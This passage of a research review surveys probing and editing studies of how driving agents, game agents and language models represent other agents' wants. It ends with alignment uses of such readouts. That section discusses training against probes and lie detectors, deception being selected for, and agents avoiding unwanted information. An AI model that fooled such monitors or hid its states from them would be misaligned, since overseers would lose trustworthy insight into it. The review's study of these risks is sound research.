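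Failed edits are also ambiguous. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe predicted fairly well how committed an agent was to its next action, but targeted edits produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random edits. The paper warns against concluding that the representation has no effect on behaviour, since it may have an effect that these edits couldn't control.

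### Other cars on the road

The driving study by Jeon and colleagues applies this procedure to representations of other agents. They compared a policy trained to imitate recorded human driving with one trained on reward while simulated cars drove among one another. They also tested SMART, a model trained to predict the paths of many vehicles. All three used scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second recordings of real traffic.

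The probes had to say which cell of an 8×8 grid another car would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. The grid covered 100 by 100 metres around the policy's own car, so each cell was 12.5 metres wide. The researchers scored each probe by its F1, averaged over the cells, and subtracted the F1 of a probe trained on the raw input. The table gives this gain for policies trained on different numbers of scenes:

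| Training scenes | Imitation, 1 s ahead | Reward, 1 s ahead | Imitation, 4 s ahead | Reward, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.073 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| 5,000 | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.019 | −0.008 |
| 80,000 | 0.061 | – | 0.016 | – |

The reward-trained policy started with a much larger gain than the imitation policy. At the one-second horizon, its gain peaked at 1,000 scenes and then fell almost to where it began. At four seconds, its gain disappeared. Jeon and colleagues write that the reward-trained policy still had the larger gain at 10,000 scenes, but their figures mostly contradict this. Its gain was smaller at one, three and four seconds, and only slightly larger at two.

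Its driving improved over the same range. The share of cars that reached their goal rose from 49% to 99%, and the collision rate between vehicles fell from 9.1% to 2.3%. A policy that chooses a new action every tenth of a second may have little use for a forecast four seconds ahead, in which case reward alone wouldn't train it to keep one.

However, the policies trained on more scenes also trained for up to ten times as many steps. Their probes had more examples too, which can improve the raw-input probe and so shrink the gain even if the policy's representation stays the same. The gains are also small in absolute terms. For the imitation policy, the F1 for other cars stayed below 0.10, while probes for the policy's own future position scored above 0.50.

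Once they had trained on enough scenes, both policies represented nearby cars better than distant ones, but they didn't clearly represent approaching cars better than ones moving away, which may be a problem in an emergency. Jeon and colleagues looked at episodes that ended in a collision and compared the probe's signal shortly before the crash with its average over whole episodes. For the imitation policy, the signal was weak and spread out at four, three and two seconds before impact, and became concentrated around the policy's own car only in the last second (ten steps). The reward-trained policy showed the same pattern, though it crashed so rarely that there was little data.

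These episodes all ended in crashes, so we expect late recognition to be more common in them than in driving generally. Comparing them with near misses would show whether cars that avoided crashing had represented the danger earlier.

The researchers also removed other cars from the scenes, which should make driving easier. Instead, the policy's car drove off the road more often and made less progress towards its goal. Other cars evidently influence these policies partly in ways unrelated to avoiding them.

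### Editing another car's future

Jeon and colleagues then edited what the networks represented about a particular car, o. They took the probe weights for the cell l where they wanted the network to expect that car, averaged them over the set S of time horizons, and added them to the car's features in an early layer:

g′ₒ = gₒ + (α/|S|) Σₛ wₗˢ

They left the features of every other car alone. A second set of probes then decoded the policy's plan for its own car from a later stage of the network. In some scenes, the edit put the other car in the way, and the plan should have changed to avoid it. In others, the edit corrected a wrong prediction, and the plan should have improved. The table shows how often the decoded plan changed as expected:

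| Edit | Imitation | Reward | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other car put in the way, or moved to allow a change of speed | 28 of 43 | 32 of 53 | 33 of 51 |
| Wrong prediction corrected | 8 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| All edits | 36 of 59 | 37 of 58 | 40 of 64 |

The totals were all between 61% and 64%, but the policies differed in which changes they made. The imitation policy changed its route in 20 of 23 cases and sped up in only 4 of 15. The reward-trained policy changed its route in 12 of 21 cases and sped up in 11 of 16.

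These results suggest that information about other cars reaches the part of the network that represents the policy's own plan. They are weaker evidence than the Sokoban results because the outcome is what another probe decodes. Nobody let the edited policy keep driving to see whether it braked or changed lanes, and the decoded plan might change while the action stays the same.

The totals also leave out random edits. Jeon and colleagues show a few examples in which they gave the other car a random future position. The plan didn't change in some and turned into a zigzag in one. Without a success rate for random edits, we can't tell how much of the 61–64% depends on what the edit meant.

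The edited variable is where a car will be, which is among the easiest things to know about another agent. A driver who pulls out may want to overtake, turn off or avoid a pothole, and the grid cell is the same in each case. The study's appendix even lists other cars' goal coordinates among the policies' inputs, so the policies may not have needed to infer where anyone was going. (The list leaves out the cars' positions, so this entry could be a mistake.)

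### Training an agent to use its own readout

Researchers can train an agent to use a readout instead of testing whether it does. Roy and colleagues at DeepMind developed Causal Self-Talk to do this. Their agent has a decoder that turns its memory mₜ into a readable message zₜ about what the agent believes. They call the message correlationally faithful if the agent's behaviour usually fits it, and causally faithful if changing the message changes the behaviour to match.

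An ordinary decoder can't be causally faithful, because nothing depends on its output. The obvious remedy is to feed the message back to the agent at the next step, along with the new observation x:

mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₜ)

This hardly helps. The message comes from the memory, so it tells the agent almost nothing that the memory doesn't already contain, and training has no reason to make the agent use it. Roy and colleagues therefore sometimes replace the memory with an older one during training. In their experiments, this was always the memory from the start of the episode:

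m′ₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, m₀)

The agent has now lost everything it learned in the episode except what the message contains, so it has to use the message to do well. They tried three ways to train it after such a reset:

- In the reward version, the agent carries on playing from the reset memory and learns from the reward it gets.
- In the memory version, a loss ‖m′ₜ₊₁ − mₜ₊₁‖² trains it to rebuild the memory it would have had.
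- In the policy version, a loss trains it to choose the same actions as it would have chosen without the reset.

The test took place in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each containing an identical duck. Each duck had a nonsense name, such as "dax", which the agent could read only by entering the room and looking at the duck. The agent was rewarded for collecting the duck named in its instructions, then returned to the central room for the next trial. The names had a 10% chance of being shuffled between trials, so the agent had to remember where each duck was and notice when this changed. The researchers trained the decoder on the true locations.

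To measure causal faithfulness, the researchers inserted a message that placed the requested duck in a random room and recorded how often the agent went to that room next. With an ordinary decoder, the inserted message had no effect, and feeding the decoder's messages back to the agent raised the rate only slightly above chance. All three versions of Causal Self-Talk raised the rate substantially, and the agents' messages still matched their ordinary behaviour about as well as before. All the agents earned similar rewards.

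Those messages listed where the agent believed each duck was. Results were weaker when the message was a sentence about one duck, such as one giving the colour of the room it was in. The reward version still worked best and the policy version worked moderately well, but the memory version either had little effect or disrupted learning. The researchers also shuffled the names before every trial and told the agent the new locations through the message. Agents trained with Causal Self-Talk could use these locations to earn reward, so the message can be used to control the agent as well as to read its beliefs.

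To change an agent's belief effectively, Roy and colleagues also had to reset its memory. The experiment therefore shows that an agent with an empty memory follows the message, but not that it relies on the message in ordinary play, when its memory contains the same information. Resetting to the start of the episode also requires the message to contain everything the agent needs, which is unrealistic in a more complex game. Roy and colleagues suggest resetting to more recent memories, so that the agent learns to combine a changed message with what it already remembers.

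The messages were about ducks, not other agents. The researchers expect the method to extend to an agent's goals and plans, given suitable training data. One could also train the decoder on what a co-player wants, but this would require labels for those wants. This training would also create a new route from the represented want to behaviour, so we couldn't use it to determine whether reward alone had already produced one.

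### Work since Causal Self-Talk

Some later agents also use language between observation and action. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024), which cites Causal Self-Talk, has agents generate rules in words and learn from them. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes trained an imitation policy that acts on a generated description of the behaviour it is about to show. A user can change the agent's behaviour by replacing the description. In Overcooked, these agents earned more reward with simulated human partners than other imitation agents did. But the descriptions concern the agents' own behaviour, and the agents learned from demonstrations, not reward.

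Research on language models has moved towards making self-reports depend on the states they describe. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that training a model to explain its own internals generally worked better than training a different model to explain them. However, a report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report the activation of one of their own neurons. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text, but when the researchers overwrote the activation, the reports often did not change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other signals that usually accompanied it.

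Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by also training on overwritten values. If a is the natural activation, v a random replacement and â the model's report, their loss is roughly

L = w·ℓ(â, a) + (1 − w)·ℓ(â after setting a to v, v)

with another term to stop the model from changing too much. The new ability carried over to other positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers missing from the training. This method makes the report depend on the internal state, whereas Causal Self-Talk makes later behaviour depend on the report. A readout of what a co-player wants would need both properties before people could use it to check and correct an agent.

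Other projects train models to explain their behaviour without using activations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning a factor only if adding that factor changed its decision. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their answers, and reports that the training carries over to a different kind of test. According to the paper, no earlier training for causal self-report had been shown to generalise to a setting entirely absent from training.

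### The missing experiment

No study seems to have edited a reward-trained agent's hidden representation of a co-player's preference and then observed how the agent acted. Doering and colleagues swapped represented desires in a network that observes but does not act. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) edits a trained agent's activations to change which of two routes it prefers, but that preference is the agent's own.

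The cooking agents would be good for practising these edits. They decide which task their partner does, so editing an agent's hidden state to represent a slow partner as fast should change the task it assigns. For future work, Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related test, in which an agent starts with its hidden state from an earlier game to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. Neither test would involve what the partner wants, but they would show whether edits of this kind work.

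The market could be turned into a game that depends on what shoppers want. Each shopper prefers either apples or berries, and a robot with memory watches her for several days. On the last day, every shopper thinks the berry stall is shut and walks to the apples, so the robot can infer her preference only from the earlier days. That evening, the robot finds out from a notice whether she has since heard that the berry stall is open. It then brings one crate of fruit and earns a point if she buys it the next day. The robot trains on this reward alone, with many shoppers who take different routes and stalls that swap places.

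The researchers would train a linear probe for the shopper's preference on the robot's hidden state just before the notice, and test it on shoppers that neither the robot nor the probe had met. They would then take episodes with an apple-lover and edit the hidden state. If d is the difference between the probe's weights for berries and for apples, the edit

h′ = h − 2 · (d·h / ‖d‖²) · d

reverses the probe's verdict without making it more extreme. For example, a lead of 3 for apples becomes a lead of 3 for berries. (This leaves out any constant in the probe's scores.) After the edit, the researchers would run the same evening twice, once with each notice.

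Running both versions matters because the edit might change the robot's own plan to bring berries instead of its representation of the shopper. The two possibilities predict different crates:

| Notice | No edit | Edit changes what she wants | Edit changes only the robot's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| She still thinks the berry stall is shut | apples | apples | berries |
| She has heard that it is open | apples | berries | berries |

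A robot that represents what a shopper wants separately from what she believes should bring her berries only when she knows she can buy them. Random edits to the hidden state, of the same length, would show how often any disturbance produces this pattern. The researchers should also try replacing the whole hidden state with one from an episode in which a shopper who loves berries had made the same last walk. That state occurs naturally, so it avoids the problem of artificial activations, but it also contains everything else the robot has stored about that shopper.

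The same test could compare training objectives. Suppose another robot is rewarded only for reaching a switch, with an added loss for predicting the shopper's next walk. A probe should find her preference in this robot too, and editing it should change the robot's predictions but not how it reaches the switch. In a robot trained only on sales, the edit should change what it does with the crates. Each version would need several training runs, since one network might happen to store the preference in an unusual way.

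If the probe worked but the edit had no effect, the whole-state replacement would help explain why. If the replacement changed the crates, the robot would be using something it remembered about the shopper, but in a form the probe's direction didn't control. If the replacement had no effect either, the robot probably wouldn't be using the preference the probe had found.

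## Language models: prediction first, reward afterwards

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of human writing. They then usually train it to imitate good responses to instructions, a step known as instruction tuning. Finally, they train it on reward, which may come from human ratings, automatic checks of its answers, or winning a game. Today's most capable agents are trained this way, so studying them could show what reward adds to a network that has already learned to predict people.

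### Why text depends on what people want

Suppose a story begins: "Mara loves berries and puts up with apples. A neighbour has told her the berry stall is shut. At the market she buys a bag of". The next word is almost certainly "apples". A network that gives this word a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits. A network that tracks only what Mara likes might give it 0.1, for a loss of 3.3 bits. If Mara sees at the market that the berry stall is open, the best prediction becomes "berries", although what she wants hasn't changed.

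Knowing what a character or writer wants helps to predict words, just as knowing the partner's favourite helps to predict steps in the fruit game. Someone writing to get a refund chooses different words from someone recommending the product, and the first few sentences are evidence about which of them is writing. Much of what people write is also about people's aims and choices, whereas a partner in a video game may fill less than 1% of the picture. Wrong guesses about aims and choices therefore add more to the loss when a model predicts text than when it predicts video.

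Another advantage of text is that it includes explicit descriptions of wants. A novel often has the word "wants" right next to the behaviour it explains, whereas a recording of someone's walk has only the behaviour. Human writing is also full of the assumptions about rationality that behaviour alone can't supply, so a network trained on it can pick them up. The network learns how people attribute wants to each other, which they sometimes do wrongly.

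These arguments don't guarantee that a language model represents wants. The model can predict much of a text from the last few words, and characters often say what they want just before they act on it.

### Characters' beliefs

Most research on the internals of language models has looked for beliefs. An early study, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu et al., 2024), used stories in which a character may believe something false. The researchers trained linear probes on attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another. The probes decoded both what the character believed and what a reader who knew the whole story would believe. The researchers then shifted the activations along the probes' directions. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this changed the models' performance, including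 on tasks other than the one used to train the probes. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that a protagonist's beliefs are also linearly decodable in a model that processes video.

Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the computation step by step. In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object and may or may not see what the other does. The network gives each character, object and state something like a serial number, based on the order in which they appear. To answer a question about a character's belief, it looks up the state with the matching numbers and then retrieves the word for that state. If one character can see the other, another marker lets the network add the observed character's action to the observer's beliefs. The researchers tested this account by swapping activations between stories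 and checking whether the answers changed as predicted.

This is much more detailed evidence than a probe can give, and the interventions changed the models' answers. But both studies are about beliefs, and nobody seems to have traced a character's desires in the same way.

### Users

The most important other agent for a chatbot is its user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to decode a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. When they edited the activations, the chatbot's answers changed to match the edited traits. These lasting traits aren't wants, though they may help to predict what a user wants.

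Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested whether a linear probe on a small language model's hidden states could identify which of two replies to the same request a person had preferred. The probe was right for about 61% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier version of the paper had reported 84.5%, which shows how much such results can depend on the details of the evaluation. A probe could also reach 61% by detecting what most people like in a reply, such as clarity. To show that the model represents a particular user's preferences, a probe would have to predict different choices for two users who disagree.

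### Opponents in games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies three open models of 20 to 70 billion parameters in games with hidden information. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and a table gives the points for each combination. Linear probes decoded how often an opponent tended to play A, which card an opponent held in a poker game, and which player in a word game didn't know the secret word. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' own answers to the same questions.

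One condition came close to testing whether the models represent what an opponent wants. The opponent was one of two types with different payoffs, and the prompt gave both payoff tables without saying which applied. Probes identified the opponent's type poorly, sometimes hardly better than chance. When the types differed only in how often they played A, and the prompt gave those frequencies, probe accuracy was above 75% for the larger models.

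The paper's example prompt suggests one reason. In that game, whatever the model wins the opponent loses:

| Model plays | First type: opponent plays A / B | Second type: opponent plays A / B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.7 / 9.1 | 5.0 / 8.8 |
| B | 8.5 / 4.2 | 8.6 / 0.4 |

Each type plays A just often enough that the model can't gain by favouring either action. For the first type, this frequency q satisfies

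3.7q + 9.1(1 − q) = 8.5q + 4.2(1 − q)

which gives q ≈ 0.51. For the second type, q = 0.70. Even an ideal observer who had worked out both numbers would identify the type only about 78% of the time after 15 rounds. Knowing the type wouldn't help the model score either, because A and B earn the same on average against both. Llama 3.1 70B chose a best response in 94% of games in this condition, but this is hard to interpret if many of the games were like the example. A better test would use opponents whose different payoffs lead to clearly different behaviour and call for different replies.

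Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the models used the information the probes decoded. They added the probe's weights for a different opponent strategy to the hidden state. In about 70% of trials, this brought the model's play closer to how it would play against such an opponent, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, the success rate for one model was roughly at chance.

The models evidently had more information than they used. Llama's play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. Choosing the best response to the opponent strategy that the probe decoded would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement. Newer models may do better. GPT-5.4 mini played nearly as well as its stated beliefs allowed with two actions, but fell further short with three. The researchers couldn't probe that model because its activations aren't public.

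### Opponents that follow a fixed rule

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tracked a model's view of its opponent as the model reasoned about a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent followed one of five fixed rules. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent and one about the model's own next action, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer.

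| Opponent | Identified before → after reasoning | Probability of the best action before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Plays at random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Cooperates until the first defection | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Copies the model's last move | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

The model's answer about the opponent tended to change before its answer about what to do. When the opponent always cooperated, the model's answer about it typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning, while its choice of action settled only at the end.

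Reasoning made the model play worse against the opponent that copied its last move. Once both players are defecting, this opponent behaves like one that always defects. The model could have told the two apart by cooperating once and checking the opponent's next move. Instead, it increasingly classified the opponent as one that always defects, and kept defecting.

The researchers also estimated which words the model's intermediate activations were making more likely. In one round, "exploit" and related words appeared among these 605 word fragments before the model wrote anything about exploitation. It is unclear whose aim these words described. Across all games, they were most common when the model played opponents it could exploit, so they may often have reflected its own opportunities. The researchers didn't edit any activations. Each opponent followed a rule, so it had no wants for the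 model to represent.

### What the other side wants in a negotiation

Negotiation games give players different preferences. In Deal-or-No-Deal, for example, two players divide books, hats and balls, and each has private values for the items. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters on four such games. Before any negotiation training, the model correctly answered questions about the other side's preferences 61.8% of the time and correctly predicted the other side's next action about 54% of the time.

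They then trained the model to imitate a stronger one that wrote down what the other side wanted, chose an action, and predicted the response. Accuracy on preferences rose only to 63–71%, while accuracy on next actions rose by about 30 percentage points. Across the trained models, the quality of deals correlated with accuracy on actions but hardly with accuracy on preferences. This may be partly because accuracy on preferences varied so little, so it would be premature to conclude that knowing what the other side wants doesn't help.

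Other negotiation studies also suggest that models make poor use of this knowledge. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave some agents a list of their partner's preferences. These agents often described the preferences correctly early in their written reasoning, but this had little effect on their strategy. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), agents reached agreement almost every time but lost 20.5% of the available joint value. When the researchers changed an agent's own stake but kept the conversation the same, the agent's estimate of its partner's preferences changed too. We might expect this mistake from a system that partly assumes others are like itself, as Self Other-Modeling does by design.

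All three studies measured what the models wrote. A probe might find more accurate representations of preferences inside the models than their text shows, as Sobotka and colleagues' probes did for other hidden facts.

### Removing a direction while the game runs on

Each action in a game becomes part of the history that both players respond to, so changing a single answer doesn't show how an edit affects the whole game. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) therefore edited a model at every move and let the game continue.

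The models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and other games, either silently or with an exchange of one-sentence messages before each move. Without messages, they often alternated between the two actions. Averaged over four models and four games, they switched actions 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them.

To find out what inside the network produced this stability, the researchers compared activations for two kinds of message from the partner, one stressing mutual benefit and the other putting the sender first. The difference between the average activations gave a direction d of length 1. They included both possible previous moves by the partner equally, so that d wouldn't simply represent what the partner had just done. Whenever the model chose an action, they removed this direction from its hidden state:

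h′ = h − (h·d)d

The experiments did not alter the model's message-writing. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the direction at layer 22 of Qwen 2.5 7B raised switching from 6% to 70%. The model remained confident in each choice while alternating between them, so it had not become random. Removal had no significant effect up to layer 18, but it increased switching at layers 20, 22 and 24 in both models tested.

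This is strong evidence that something in this direction affects play over a whole game, but weaker evidence about what the direction represents. Messages about mutual benefit also recommended a different action from selfish ones, so the direction might encode the recommended action instead of the partner's attitude. Lorè and colleagues compared adding the direction with adding random ones, but ran no random control for removing it.

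The second model, Falcon 3 7B, gives another reason for caution, because removing the direction may have disrupted more than its response to messages. If the edit only made a model ignore its partner's messages, the model should play roughly as it does without them. Qwen's 70% is at least near its 85% without messages. But removing the direction at layer 20 raised Falcon's switching rate by 58 percentage points, so Falcon must have switched at least 58% of the time, compared with 52% in games without messages.

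At most, the direction represents what the partner claims to be aiming for in this round. The partner might be lying, and every player had the same payoffs, so the experiment didn't remove a representation of what the partner wants. It is still a useful example of how to test for such representations.

### What reward training adds or removes

Reward from human ratings should favour representing what people want, because a reply scores better if it gives the user what they asked for. But if the raters are anonymous, the network can do well by learning what people generally like and taking the rest from the request, so training does little to encourage inferring one person's lasting preferences. With other rewards, such as passing a programming test, the user's preferences may not matter.

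Reward training could sharpen a representation that prediction created, connect it to action, leave it unused, or erase it. The best way to find out would be to run the same probe before and after reward training. The closest study is *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), which was designed to test whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback affects how well probes decode beliefs. In the published version, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning and larger size both substantially improved models' representations of others' beliefs. They used control tasks to check that the probes weren't relying on spurious correlations, and found that editing the activations corrected some wrong answers. However, these representations were sensitive to small changes in prompt wording.

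Sobotka and colleagues found less of a difference. They compared versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning, and both showed the same pattern. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' own answers, and accuracy fell as the opponent's type became harder to infer.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of reward. Turning a base model into an assistant includes training on example answers, which also uses a predictive loss on new text, so an improvement could come from those examples. Behaviour is an even less reliable guide. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning may make answers more appropriate to a conversation, and that earlier comparisons were mostly between models that also differed in size or design.

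A more direct attempt to study reward training comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray one another. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-235B to play it. The model gained or lost 1 point for each supply centre it won or lost, with smaller rewards and penalties for its overall position, for sending messages and for technical errors. Training compared each game's total reward R with the average of a group of 16 games:

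advantage = R − average R of the group

and made the actions in better-than-average games more likely. A record of one game was about 50,000 word fragments long, so this gives very little feedback compared with predicting every word. It seems more likely to adjust how a model uses what it already represents than to build a detailed new model of the other players. But nothing in the loss penalised the model for drifting away from its original version, so it could also have lost information that didn't help it win.

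We can't tell from Yan and colleagues' analysis which of these happened. They passed the game transcripts through a different language model, Gemma, and used a sparse autoencoder to break Gemma's activations down into features that people can often name. They looked for features that changed during training. Some of these features, such as the player asking questions to gather intelligence or proposing to divide the map into spheres of influence, helped other language models tell early transcripts from late ones. But the features describe the text the trained model produced. The researchers never examined the trained model's own activations, so they couldn't have found what it represented about other players' aims.

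Reward training changes how models behave towards others. In a buying game studied by Hua and colleagues, the model revealed its spending limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages before training, and reinforcement learning almost eliminated these disclosures. But their experiments on inferring preferences used models trained by imitation, so it remains unclear whether reward also improved the model's idea of what the seller wanted.

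No study seems to have run the same probe for another agent's wants before and after reward training, so the effects of prediction and reward have not been separated in language models. The usual training sequence could never separate them completely, because that would require comparison with a model trained only on reward. There is no practical way to train one, since a network with random weights that had to negotiate for reward would produce gibberish and hardly ever make a deal.

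The effect of adding reward would be much easier to measure. In Deal-or-No-Deal, the experimenter knows each player's private values, so they can serve as labels for probes. One could save a model after predictive training, after instruction tuning, and after reinforcement learning on deals, and run all three versions on the same recorded negotiations. A fourth version could start from the same instruction-tuned model and train for just as long on a reward unrelated to the other player, such as solving arithmetic problems. If probes decoded the other player's values better only after training on deals, that training would have improved the representation. If probes did equally well on all four versions, but editing the representation changed offers only in the version trained on deals, that training would have taught the model to use a representation it had already learned from prediction.

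## What a legible concept of others' wants could do for alignment

Language models may already have learned some concept of what people want by predicting text, though nobody has isolated it. If researchers could isolate it and read it as a named variable, they might make it the target of an agent's motivation, use it to check what the agent thinks its user wants, or calculate reward from it. None of these uses would follow automatically from finding the variable, because an agent can know what people want without caring whether they get it.

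### A target for the agent's own motivation

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, asks whether ordinary training might produce a usable target without anyone designing it. The first obstacle he raises is that a model can predict a person's behavior without identifying which part of the model represents the person's values. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict everything the person did, so in a sense it would contain their values. But nobody could give an agent those values as a goal, because nothing in the simulation marks which pattern of molecules they are. Wentworth calls this marking the embedding.

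The same is true of trees, yet networks trained for prediction often have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of whatever about an object matters far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to someone across a field, because noise in the air wipes out their effects. A network with limited capacity can't track the molecules anyway, so it does better with the summary.

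Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would learn a simple embedding of human values at about 70%. He has since said he is surer that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are. This matters because a network could have clear concepts of berries, health and friendship without a concept of how much a particular person wants each of them.

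The next step is to train the network on feedback about what people want. Feedback is only a proxy, but a network that already has a simple concept of human values could use that concept to predict most of the feedback. The hope is that the network does this and never learns where feedback and values differ.

A network trained on people's ratings may learn what they say or approve of instead of what they want. Suppose raters choose between two answers. In 970 of 1,000 cases they approve of the answer they want, and in the other 30 they approve of the other one, for example because it flatters them. They also press the wrong button 10% of the time. A network that predicts ratings from what people want is right in 876 cases on average, and one that predicts them from what people approve of is right in 900. The expected difference is only two or three answers after 100 ratings, which training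 might not pick up, but it grows to 2,400 after 100,000 ratings.

So the feedback has to be good enough to point to values but too poor to reveal how the raters work. Wentworth concedes that no feedback may meet both conditions. He gives this step a 10–20% chance of working if the embedding is there, and the whole path about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He most expects it to fail through deception, since trying many kinds of training and keeping the agents that seem to do what people want selects for that appearance.

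Even those odds may be too high, because approval also looks like a natural abstraction by the same test. What people say and approve of has effects far away, and a language model's training text consists of what people said. A predictive network would probably learn concepts of both what people want and what they approve of, but feedback directly records only their approval.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a more deliberate version for model-based agents, which have a world model that learns by prediction and a separate part that scores plans. In a simplified picture, the score is a weighted sum of the concepts b that a plan brings to mind:

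V = w·b

Developers would find the activations for a concept such as human flourishing and give it a large positive weight. If a plan activates "people flourish" at 0.8 and "uses electricity" at 0.5, and the weights are 10 and −1, the plan scores 7.5. The agent's motivation then doesn't depend on the feedback happening to have the right amount of noise. But the developers would still have to pick the right concept, and a different one, "what people call flourishing", may be active in every example they use to find it.

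### Checking what an agent takes people to want

A readable representation of what a person wants could be useful even if the agent's motivation isn't built around it. For example, the goal predictions in AssistanceZero would let a builder notice that the assistant predicted a tower where the plan had a cottage. Such a representation is also easier to check than most things inside a network, because the person can often say whether it is right.

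However, a label that fits in training may not fit elsewhere. Lie detection, which has been tested much more than readouts for wants, shows how easily this can happen. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compared the activations of language models trained to give wrong answers with those of honest versions. In most of the models, a linear classifier could tell the two apart, even in a subject area it had not been trained on. But the direction it found may not represent dishonesty, because training on unrelated data also left a fairly strong linear signature, the direction failed on paraphrases of the same questions, and steering the models along it had no reliable effect.

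Anthropic cites a similar problem in *Liars' Bench* (2025), where detectors failed to generalize from one type of lie to another, possibly because researchers had trained many detectors on lies that the models wouldn't have told on their own. A probe for wants trained on scripted users could fail on real users for the same reason.

The check would also tend to fail when people most need it. A probe that detected shoppers' destinations instead of their wants would be wrong about a shopper who wants berries but goes elsewhere because she thinks the berry stall is shut, and a supervisor would have no reason to doubt the readout. Even an accurately labelled unit may leak other information to the policy.

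Asking the shopper would catch this mistake. But checking readouts against people's own accounts favours a variable that tracks what people say they want rather than what they actually want. Making the agent act on the readout, as Causal Self-Talk tries to do, wouldn't help enough either, because a variable can control behaviour and still change its meaning in a new situation.

### Putting the readout in the reward

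Suppose a robot earns reward whenever its variable for "the shopper has what she wants" is high. Nobody would then have to define a good outcome for every shopper. Byrnes calls this approach interpretability-in-the-loop training.

The standard objection is that training against a readout makes it unreliable. If the robot's internal state is b, produced by weights φ, and the readout is p·b, then training that can adjust φ to increase p·b can do so without making any shopper happier. The robot might still represent a shopper's disappointment accurately, in a direction the readout doesn't cover. Experiments with lie detectors have had mixed results. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning guided by probes made models more honest, while *Avoiding AI Deception* found that training with a detector led to honesty if the detector caught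 most lies and to deception if it missed many.

Byrnes accepts the objection for ordinary networks but thinks whether it holds in general depends on how the agent learns. His example is compassion. People can feel glad or distressed about a faraway friend when nothing they see or hear at that moment shows how the friend is doing. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to something in its learned model of the world, and this response is a form of interpretability in the loop.

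He suggests that this works, up to a point, because beliefs and desires are trained by different signals. In the notation above, only prediction errors change φ, and reward changes only w, the weights that score plans. Reward therefore can't directly teach the brain to misjudge how the friend is doing. If someone wrongly believed that a friend was well, the friend's next phone call would produce a prediction error and correct the belief.

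The defence applies only to systems that separate the two kinds of learning. In a language model, the same weights serve both prediction and choice, and reward training changes them all. An agent like Dreamer is closer to what Byrnes has in mind. Since blocking the reward gradients to its world model did fairly little harm, such an agent might not lose much if its world model were trained without them.

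*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes a related precaution for language models, which is to use a lie detector only to label example responses. A reward model learns from those labels, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores, so it never trains directly against the detector. The language model can still learn from any lies the detector missed.

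Separating beliefs from desires doesn't prevent every failure either. Byrnes points out that if an agent happens on a harmful plan that doesn't lower the readout, it will be rewarded and repeat the plan. Rewards for partial versions of such a plan could also lead the agent to it step by step. An agent can also choose what to find out. A robot that never looks at shoppers after a sale will keep expecting them to be satisfied, much as someone might avoid visiting a sick friend because the visits are painful. Byrnes thinks the approach deserves study but may not be viable.

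### Knowing what someone wants and caring about it

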